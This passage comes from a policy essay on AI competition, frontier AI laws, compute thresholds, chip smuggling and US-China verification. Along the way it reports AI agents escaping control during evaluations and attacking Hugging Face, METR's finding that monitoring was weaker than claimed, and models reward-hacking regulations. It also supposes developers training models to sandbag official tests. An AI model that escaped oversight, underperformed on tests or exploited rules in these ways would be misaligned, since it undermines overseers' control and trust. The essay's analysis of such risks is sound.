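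Competition also limits what outsiders may publish. METR received extensive private data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is one of the clearest cases of rivalry reducing public knowledge about risk. But Anthropic may also have had a safety reason, since helping others build more capable systems faster could be dangerous.

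The outside reviews give limited reassurance about the models themselves. In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, in July, its models had posed a low catastrophic risk from misalignment (harmful goals or behaviour that people didn't intend). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of their safeguards or training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR also thought that monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

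That review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could have blocked the review's publication. But according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. In a separate review in November, METR found that the July models also posed little catastrophic risk through automated AI research, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for it (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

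If models' limited capabilities are the main protection against catastrophe, that protection will weaken as models improve. In that case, the absence of a catastrophe so far is also little evidence about whether competition has damaged safety work, because there would have been none even with weak safeguards.

### Ratings of company safety

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, publishes the best-known comparison of safety at AI companies, the *AI Safety Index*. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The table also includes scores from the summer 2025 edition.

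| Company | Summer 2025 score | Summer 2026 score | Summer 2026 grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.33 | F |

Of the seven companies in both editions, six improved and xAI got worse. But since the winter 2025 edition, OpenAI's grade has fallen from C+ to C, and xAI and DeepSeek have dropped from D to F. The institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, which makes small changes hard to interpret. The scores show no steady decline, but they don't show that safety has kept up with capability either. No company got better than a D+ on existential safety, which includes plans for keeping very powerful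 AI under control.

The gap between Anthropic's and Mistral's scores is much larger than most of the year's score changes. All nine companies face strong competition, so differences in leadership, money and national laws probably affect their scores too. The companies nearest the frontier generally score best. This fits the prediction that leaders can be more cautious, but they may also score well because richer companies can afford to write more safety documents.

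The grades partly measure openness. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that they rely largely on public material, plus a survey that only five companies completed. The four that didn't answer have the four lowest scores. The institute hopes that publishing the grades will pressure companies to improve (Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026)). If it works, companies could start competing for better grades, though some may find it easier to improve their documents than their safety work.

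### How strong is the case?

The evidence that competition has weakened safety promises is strong. Anthropic cited rivals when it gave up its promise to pause, and OpenAI added a clause about them to its policy. The evidence that competition shortened testing at OpenAI is moderately strong. Several employees' accounts are consistent with the timing of one major launch, but nobody has published the decisions that led to shorter tests. The evidence that competition contributed to the 2026 incidents is weak. Known errors explain much of what happened, and the companies' later pauses show that competition doesn't always prevent an expensive delay.

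Companies already hold records that could give a better answer. For each model, a company could compare the number of days of safety testing it planned with the number it carried out. Call the difference the shortfall, $S$. If a rival made a surprise announcement between the plan and the launch, the model goes into one group, and if not, into the other. The estimated effect of rivals is then

$$\text{effect} = \bar S_{\text{announcement}} - \bar S_{\text{no announcement}},$$

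where the bars mean averages. If testing fell nine days short after rivals' announcements and four days short at other times, competition would account for about five days. The other four would reflect ordinary haste or poor planning. This works only for announcements that the company didn't expect, because it might have already shortened its plan to prepare for the others. It would also miss any general pressure that makes every plan too short.

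Other useful records include safety staff's requests for more time, managers' replies, tests that managers waived, and the share of computing power spent on safety work. METR has asked companies to log incidents in which agents defy their developers' intentions and to open the most serious ones to outside investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators could ask both why the agents misbehaved and why managers let a risky test continue. Embedded evaluators could collect the same figures at several companies and publish only the averages, which would reveal little of use to rivals.

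## Evidence on whether developers evade rules

The first binding duties written for frontier AI took effect in August 2025, so developers have had little time to evade them. US export controls on AI chips have been in force longer and have been evaded much more. Two older cases, from the car industry and from biology, show what can happen to a rule over a decade.

### What the first laws require

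California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and puts its strictest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The main duties, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, are to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new frontier model, and not lie about its risks or about whether the developer follows the framework. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

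New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The law originally had a cost test and covered distilled models, which are smaller models that learn from a larger one. Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* explains that amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording.

The EU's AI Act covers more models. Its strictest requirements start at $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the EU can also designate a smaller model as risky, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

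| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new frontier models | Similar to California's | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks, protect models from theft |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
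| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Stage in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

Illinois has also passed a law like California's, which makes outside audits compulsory. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving the state ways to check their claims. None of these laws limits how fast a company may develop AI. Complying costs frontier developers little, so they have little reason to hide or move.

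### Breaches and gaps

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the special safeguards that OpenAI's framework requires for models with a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards were only for models that could also act independently for long periods, but it admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. SB 53 lets each developer write the framework it must follow, so a developer that writes vaguely leaves itself room to avoid the requirements later, even if unintentionally.

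The attack on Hugging Face that July was a more serious test of the law. According to Mission Local, a state emergency official told legislators that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 requires reports on a limited set of incidents that happen outside an evaluation, and OpenAI's agents had escaped during an evaluation. So OpenAI didn't evade the reporting duty, because the duty the legislature wrote didn't cover the attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI then asked the state for a stricter law. A company that planned to dodge the law would be unlikely to ask for that, although it might also want stricter duties for its rivals.

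In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, rather than directly under SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had disclosed only 27 to the public (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). It also alleges that the company refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of (California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

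This is the strongest evidence so far that a frontier developer has hidden something from a regulator, but it is one side's account and no court has ruled on it. Even if the figures are right, the undisclosed incidents may not have broken SB 53, since they too happened during tests. The penalties also may not deter developers. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, or $200,000 each if a court counts 80 incidents as 80 violations. A court could count differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits and change its practices, which could cost far more.

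As of early December 2026, no regulator seems to have fined a developer under SB 53 or the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, but that doesn't prove developers obey them. The legislator who chairs California's privacy committee said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### Moving away, or staying out of Europe

No frontier developer is known to have moved its research because of these laws. Moving would often be pointless, because the EU's duties apply to any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever it trained the model. Developers also can't easily make a separate version for each strict jurisdiction. According to an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, companies can't afford 50 training runs for 50 states, so one state's rule on development affects users everywhere. The article raises this as an objection to state laws,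 but it is also a reason to think developers will find them hard to escape.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to show they comply with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, saying the code went far beyond the act. Meta still has to obey the act and show in some other way that it does, so its refusal isn't evasion.

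Some companies have withheld or delayed products in Europe. In 2024, Meta withheld its Llama models that handle images, and Apple delayed its AI features for iPhones. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora elsewhere in December 2024 and in the EU about two months later. But Meta's main complaint was about privacy law, Apple blamed competition law, and all three decisions came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied. These decisions show that regulation can keep a product from Europeans, at least for a while. They did nothing to slow the research, and they aren't evidence that anyone avoided safety work.

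Developers have had more success weakening rules before they become law. A company that gets a requirement removed at that stage has no need to move a laboratory to avoid it. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. OpenAI's leaders opposed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Lancieri and colleagues write that technology companies used the international AI race as an argument for the veto. Versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act also required outside evaluations, but legislators removed those requirements. CSIS links the removals to industry opposition.

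### How a computation threshold misses its target

Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* compares it to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. A common approximation for the first and longest stage of training is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens (pieces of text) that the model learns from. For example, a model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about $9\times10^{25}$ operations, just under the American threshold. SB 53 counts later training too. If the developer then spends another 20% on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, the total rises to $1.08\times10^{26}$ and the model is covered.

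The threshold is easy to calculate, and a developer can do so before training starts. But it only measures what went into a model. Suppose a dangerous ability takes $10^{26}$ operations to produce this year, and better methods cut that amount to a third every year. After $t$ years, it takes

$$C_t = \frac{10^{26}}{3^t}.$$

After one year, reaching the same ability takes $3.3\times10^{25}$ operations, which is below the American threshold. After three years it takes $3.7\times10^{24}$, which is below the European threshold too, even though nobody in this example has tried to avoid a rule.

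Some models that advanced the frontier already seem to fall below SB 53's compute threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed on 4 December that Anthropic had used less than this to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. A reply to that post notes that the statement doesn't rule out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. If any model did, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53 and must have a framework, but it wouldn't have to publish the law's reports for models below the threshold.

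The evidence suggests that Anthropic was not deliberately staying under the threshold. A developer dodging the threshold would want to use as much computation as it could without crossing it, so its models would cluster just below $10^{26}$. But Kaplan says that "in many cases they used considerably less". Efficient training also saves money, which is reason enough to do it. According to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), an earlier model, Claude 3.7, did come in just under $10^{26}$. But Anthropic released it in February 2025, after President Trump had rescinded the executive order that used this figure and before California passed SB 53, so there was no such US rule to dodge. Anthropic also published a framework for complying with SB 53 before the law took effect.

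The same threshold can also cover too many models. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above $10^{26}$ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Maldonado reports Epoch's projection of roughly 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. So a law meant for a handful of dangerous systems could eventually cover hundreds of ordinary ones while missing efficient models at the frontier.

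Adding a second condition can make the problem worse. SB 1047 applied only to models that used more than $10^{26}$ operations and cost over $100 million to train. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* cites a projection that the cost of such a training run would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. Models could then have exceeded the computing threshold but fallen outside the bill because they cost too little to train.

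Laws could use other tests, and each would miss different developers.

| What the law measures | What it can miss | How a developer might escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Efficient models and small models derived from large ones | By training with fewer operations |
| Revenue | A well-funded company that sells little | By putting off sales, which is rarely worth it |
| Spending on AI research | A capable model that cost little to make | By moving the spending to a partner |
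| Capability | Dangers that the tests don't cover | By making the model do badly in the tests |

Carnegie Endowment (2025) favours rules that apply to a company based on its annual spending on AI research or computing. This test is hard to evade because a company is unlikely to cut its whole research budget to avoid publishing a safety framework. It would also cover a company that has raised billions from investors but has no products, which California's revenue test exempts from the strictest duties.

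A capability test measures the danger most directly. The EU has a partial one: a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is less capable than the most advanced models, and officials can designate a capable model that falls below the threshold. But nobody knows exactly what a model can do until its developer has trained it, which is too late for a rule about training. Pretraining loss, the measure behind OpenAI's perplexity proposal, is available earlier, but Kaplan points out that it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning.

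A law that combines two tests works best if meeting either one is enough to cover a developer. A company that spends above a certain amount could have basic duties, and the developer of any model that passes a capability threshold could have more, however little computation the model used. An agency would have to keep both thresholds current. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes how Congress could write a general definition and let an agency update the technical one.

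### Chip export controls

The most persistent evasion in AI has involved hardware. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Chips that met only one of these conditions were still allowed, so Nvidia, the leading designer, soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but kept most of the computing speed of its best chips.

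A year later, the government dropped the connection test and restricted those chips too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which computed much more slowly but was still good at running trained models. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20, and that summer it began allowing sales again in return for a share of the revenue.

The redesigned H800 largely defeated the first rule's purpose, and the Chinese company DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the second rule, but that rule still partly worked because the chip gave up a lot of the performance that matters for training.

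Other buyers broke the law. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the trade is hard to observe. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced a case in which a smuggling network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Chinese companies have also used restricted chips without importing them, by renting them in data centres in other countries.

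Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chips being diverted. On 3 December 2026, he told a Senate hearing that he now believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled, PBS News reports in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also said that Nvidia had complied with the controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company, according to Newsweek. His change of mind matters because Nvidia has a commercial interest in playing down smuggling, but it is little help in estimating how many chips got through.

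The export controls probably influenced which savings Chinese engineers looked for, but there is no good evidence that the controls left China ahead of where it would have been with unlimited chips. DeepSeek's engineers reworked their training methods around the H800's slow connections, and V3 was cheap to train for its ability. But every developer has a reason to save computing power, and Amodei argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's savings were about what one would expect from the industry's normal progress. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and not a lack of money, which suggests that the controls hurt. DeepSeek also published many of its methods, so developers with far more chips could use them too.

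Lancieri and colleagues observe that evasion is profitable for small, valuable goods that are easy to disguise, such as drugs, and harder for bulky ones such as cars. An AI chip is small and costs tens of thousands of dollars, and its buyer may be in a country that doesn't enforce American law. A frontier developer in California, by contrast, has its data centres, staff and bank accounts where the state can reach them. So chip smuggling is good evidence about rules on selling chips, but weak evidence that American developers would hide from American inspectors.

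### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen cheated on emissions rules for years, although it was a large, visible company with factories it couldn't hide. From 2009, it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests. The cars controlled their pollution fully only during a test, and on the road they released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

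Outsiders found the problem almost by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars in ordinary driving. In 2014 the researchers reported that two Volkswagens polluted far more than the limit on the road, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars. California's regulators retested the cars, found that the problem remained, and refused to approve the next year's diesel models without an explanation. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015.

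Volkswagen installed software in about 11 million cars worldwide that detected official emissions tests and lowered emissions during them. The company pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017, some of its managers went to prison, and the affair cost it over $30 billion. The threat of punishment hadn't deterred it, presumably because its managers expected nobody to look beyond the official test.

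An AI developer could cheat similarly on a capability test by training a model to do badly in the official test and well for customers. There is no public evidence that a frontier developer has done this. Regulators could make such cheating harder by varying the tests and checking how models behave in normal use. An embedded evaluator could compare a model's official results with those the company's own engineers get. Volkswagen kept offering excuses until it risked losing a year's sales, which also shows the value of a regulator that can withhold approval.

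### Stem-cell research after 2001

Researchers responded openly to limits on stem cell funding. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. Making a new line destroyed an embryo, and Bush didn't want public money to encourage that. Privately funded work remained legal.

Some laboratories bought duplicate equipment to keep private work apart from federally funded work. Douglas Melton's group at Harvard used private money to make 17 new stem-cell lines, which it described in a medical journal in 2004. That November, California voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research. A few scientists left the country. Roger Pedersen moved from San Francisco to Cambridge, England, in 2001, though he announced the move before Bush's decision, when it was still unclear what the government would fund.

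Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) found in *Growing Stem Cells* that in the first years of the restriction, American research in the field fell 35 to 40% below the level they would have expected without it. Research then recovered, mainly through work at elite universities and with foreign partners. President Obama lifted the restriction in 2009. So the restriction delayed the research and moved much of it to richer institutions, but didn't stop it.

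Whether this counts as evasion depends on the rule's purpose. The rule worked if Bush only wanted to keep federal money out of the destruction of embryos, but private and state money largely defeated it if he wanted to prevent their destruction. A third response served either purpose: in 2006 and 2007, Shinya Yamanaka's group in Japan turned ordinary body cells into cells much like embryonic ones without using embryos. A good safety rule should encourage this kind of redesign.

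The researchers' opinion of the rule probably mattered too. Scientists broadly accepted the guidelines on recombinant DNA, while many stem-cell researchers rejected Bush's limit and found other funders.

### Which rules are hard to escape

A developer has a financial reason to evade a rule when

$$G > K + pF,$$

where $G$ is what it gains by evading, $K$ is the cost of hiding, moving or redesigning, $p$ is the chance of getting caught and $F$ is the penalty. Today's disclosure laws keep $G$ small, which is probably the main reason there is so little evasion of them to find. A speed limit would be very different. In Gan's race model, a company with $500 billion at stake gains about $13 billion by getting one month ahead of rivals that obey a common pace. If evading cost nothing and the company had an even chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $26 billion. SB 53's largest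 fine is $1 million per violation. Even the EU's 3% would come to only $1.8 billion for a company with $60 billion in revenue.

A limit on the speed of AI development therefore needs a regulator that can stop a training run or a sale, not just fine developers. Amodei's proposals would create such a regulator. He now prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power, according to Parekh.

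Rules are easy to evade when a company can change the measured number without changing the danger, as Nvidia did with the speed of the H800's chip-to-chip connections, or when it knows exactly when and how it will be tested. Rules on small goods are also easy to evade, especially when the buyers are abroad. It is much harder to escape a duty that covers a whole company because of its size and is a condition of selling in a large market. Checks on data centres are also hard to avoid, although they detect less when developers use efficient methods.

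Oversight remains weakest for dangerous models that a company uses only internally, because California learns about them mostly from summaries that developers write. An embedded evaluator could check those summaries against the original records. Employees could also report a false summary if the law protects them from retaliation. SB 53 includes that protection, but New York's legislators removed it from the RAISE Act.

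AI may also make loopholes easier to find. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Wei Liu and colleagues put language models in simulations governed by real historical regulations. Without being told to look for loopholes, the models rediscovered about 61% of the known ones, and when the researchers closed a gap, the models adapted to the new wording. The study used a fairly small model. Frontier developers will have much better ones, possibly before regulators do, so a law with a fixed definition is likely to become outdated sooner than one an agency can revise.

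## Whether rules can hold when rivals are in other countries

Congress can make Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind slow down together, so that none of them falls behind the others, but it can't require the same of DeepSeek or Alibaba. A national law that slows development can therefore delay the first dangerous system only until the nearest foreign rival builds one. If that rival is two months behind and keeps its pace, a law that holds every American company back for a year delays the first dangerous system by only two months.

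This objection matters much less for ordinary safety rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the cost of current safety bills at around 1%, and gives a guess of another 1% for the next round of demands, which are outside audits and location checks for chips. If a company that pays 1% more also advances 1% more slowly, it loses less than four days a year. The objection matters more for limits on speed, which are meant to delay development by months. Most people who want a complete pause know this, and ask for a treaty that China signs too.

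A foreign lead is a safety problem only if the foreign developer is less careful. The Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's index scored well below the leading American ones, but so did xAI and the French company Mistral.

### How much room the American lead gives

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Both countries have released much stronger models since then, so the gap may have changed. The estimate also leaves out models that companies haven't released.

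The gap in computing power looks larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Epoch AI (2026) estimated in November that the Horinger site, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, 7% is nearly two years behind. Comparing two sites could mislead, because a country can spread its chips over many. But the gap is similar for chips. The Decoder reports, from an analysis that Anthropic cites, that Huawei has about 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and will have 2% in 2027. These figures leave out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies own, smuggle or rent abroad.

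Huawei's chips are still useful. DeepSeek said in December that the chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Answering users' questions is easier than training a frontier model, which needs thousands of chips to work in sync for weeks, but each Huawei chip used to answer them can free an Nvidia chip for research.

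Chinese developers are two years behind in computing power but only seven months behind in models. Anthropic attributes the smaller gap in models to smuggled chips, rented data centres outside China, and Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones. Good engineering and published research must explain some of it too. A rival that catches up by copying slows down when there is less to copy, so AI Futures Project expects a slowdown in the United States to slow China as well.

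A little algebra shows how much this could help. Suppose the American lead is $L$ months, the United States slows down by $D$ months, and a share $\sigma$ of that delay passes on to China. The lead shrinks by $(1-\sigma)D$, so it runs out when

$$D = \frac{L}{1-\sigma}.$$

| Lead at the start | No delay passes on | Half passes on | Three quarters passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
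| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 14 months | 14 months | 28 months | 56 months |

Nobody has measured $\sigma$. The essay *America First* considers whether the United States could slow down alone, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. If so, $\sigma$ would be close to 1. DeepSeek's original work on training methods suggests a lower number, since a company that can invent methods doesn't have to wait for someone else's.

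A country also has less room to slow down than the table suggests. If it used up its whole lead, it would be level with its rival, and Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the least care when rivals are level.

### A year or two, or many years

Amodei thinks developers in democracies could take the extra year or two he wants for safety work without giving up the American lead. With a seven-month lead, a one-year delay keeps the United States ahead only if it also slows China by at least about 40% as much, and a two-year delay only if it slows China by at least about 70% as much. His plan is partly to lengthen the lead. The United States would keep its export controls while seeking China's cooperation on safety, and Amodei welcomes the steps the two governments have taken so far.

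Lifland reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown at home could make the risk very small, though he admits that Amodei never quite says so. Lifland expects the slowdown would need to last many years. He doesn't believe researchers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to make superintelligent AI safe, even if AI does much of the research. If the slowdown delayed domestic development by five years, a seven-month lead over China would last only if China were delayed by at least 88% as much, so he concludes that the plan probably needs China's agreement.

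They are partly aiming at different targets. In Gan's model, a common rule that adds twelve months lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, while getting down to 6% takes more than four extra years. The first result could satisfy someone who wants to "greatly reduce" a large risk, but not someone who wants the risk to be very small. They also disagree about the facts. A year near the end could be worth many earlier ones if AI systems can soon do reliable safety research, but not if people have to check the results slowly before they can trust them.

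The two plans could begin the same way, because AI Futures Project also thinks it may be good to start with rules at home and extend them abroad. They differ once the lead is nearly gone. Lifland wants negotiations with China well under way by then, which is one reason he would pause early. Without a treaty, Amodei's plan would have to let American companies speed up again at that point, probably when their systems are most dangerous. Lifland's fallback has the same weakness, though he would also try to slow China down to gain time.

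### What governments have agreed so far

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September 2026. The White House then announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in which the two countries would exchange views on risks and benefits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Some people have likened the channel to the Cold War hotline. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

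US trade representative Jamieson Greer said the September meeting between Trump and Xi produced "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI unchanged, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of the meeting differ. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while according to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).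 Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

None of this limits how fast anyone develops AI. The military understanding restricts how armed forces use AI, and a country could obey it while racing to superintelligence. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition" (Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). The incident channel might still help by giving officials practice at telling each other bad news, which any later agreement on speed would need.

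On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact could reach the countries that matter most.

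The compact doesn't limit how fast AI is developed either. It could do so if governments took "human control" to mean that AI may not build its own successors without people directing the work. Burnham has warned about AI that improves itself in this way. But Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so in this case the hope of a global agreement is delaying a national rule.

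### What inspectors would have to find

An agreement on speed needs a way to catch a country that breaks it. The easiest way to start is by tracking chips. Continuations compares them to nuclear material, which international inspectors count and track, and argues that advanced chips are easier to account for because their supply chains pass through only a few chokepoints. Inspectors could also make routine visits to data centres and demand access at short notice if something looked suspicious.

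The AI Futures Project's international proposal, Plan A, relies on the same idea. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others could check that it did. Plan A is also meant to discourage cheating by making progress reversible. Each side could disable the other's new chips if the deal collapsed, or the countries could put new data centres in places such as Mongolia and Canada, where a rival could destroy them without starting a world war.

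It is hard to imagine either government letting its rival shut down its newest computers. The less demanding parts of the plan seem more realistic, although the count of chips would be incomplete from the start, since nobody knows how many smuggled chips are already in China.

Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing, because a company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions, train a model or run thousands of small experiments. Inspectors would need meters on the machines or access to the company's records, and either could expose trade secrets. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than stop models at certain levels of capability. A cap seems better suited to a treaty, because two hostile governments can agree on a number more easily than on whether a model is safe.

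Algorithmic progress is the hardest thing to monitor, because a better training method may be only a few pages of text that a researcher can carry in their head. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, a secret project with 1% of the computing power used to train today's best model could match it in about four years. So even if inspectors could watch 99% of the world's AI chips, a limit on large training runs would weaken every year unless governments kept lowering it.

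Rivals may not agree on who is ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that the other was winning.

### When an agreement sustains itself

A small extension of Armstrong and colleagues' model gives an idea of how good the inspections would have to be. As before, winning is worth 1, a rival's success $1-e$, and a disaster 0. Two countries agree to wait for safety methods. The chance of disaster is $p_K$ if they keep the agreement and $p_R$ if they race. In either case, a country expects its rival to finish first with probability $w$.

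Keeping the agreement is worth $(1-p_K)(1-we)$ to that country. If it cheats, its rival finds out in time with probability $q$, and they are back in an ordinary race. Otherwise, the cheat wins. The country therefore keeps its word when

$$(1-p_K)(1-we) \ge (1-p_R)(1-qwe).$$

The table shows how likely detection has to be if keeping the agreement leaves a 10% chance of disaster.

| Chance of disaster in a race | Country | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
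|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Equal rival | 50% | No detection needed |
| 40% | Laggard with a 10% chance of winning | 94% | 39% |
| 20% | Equal rival | 88% | 63% |
| 20% | Laggard with a 10% chance of winning | 99% | 85% |

Evenly matched rivals can keep a treaty with mediocre inspections if they think a race is very dangerous, but they need good inspections if they think it is only moderately dangerous. Because this depends on how dangerous leaders believe a race is, a president who dismisses the risk makes a treaty harder to sign and to keep.

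The main obstacle to an agreement is the laggard. If the agreement preserves the current ranking, the laggard can expect to lose by complying, so it will comply only if it is nearly certain to be caught cheating. If the leader promised to share enough of the benefits to halve the enmity between them, the chance of detection needed in the more dangerous case would fall from 94% to 39%.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* warns that governments can increase the total risk from a technology by sharing safety research. Making the technology somewhat safer can tempt a state to deploy a more powerful version that it would otherwise have avoided. This is less of a problem between bitter rivals, who would have deployed the powerful version anyway. Sharing safety methods with China might therefore be most useful when relations are bad, although it is also hardest to arrange then.

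### Pressure and cooperation

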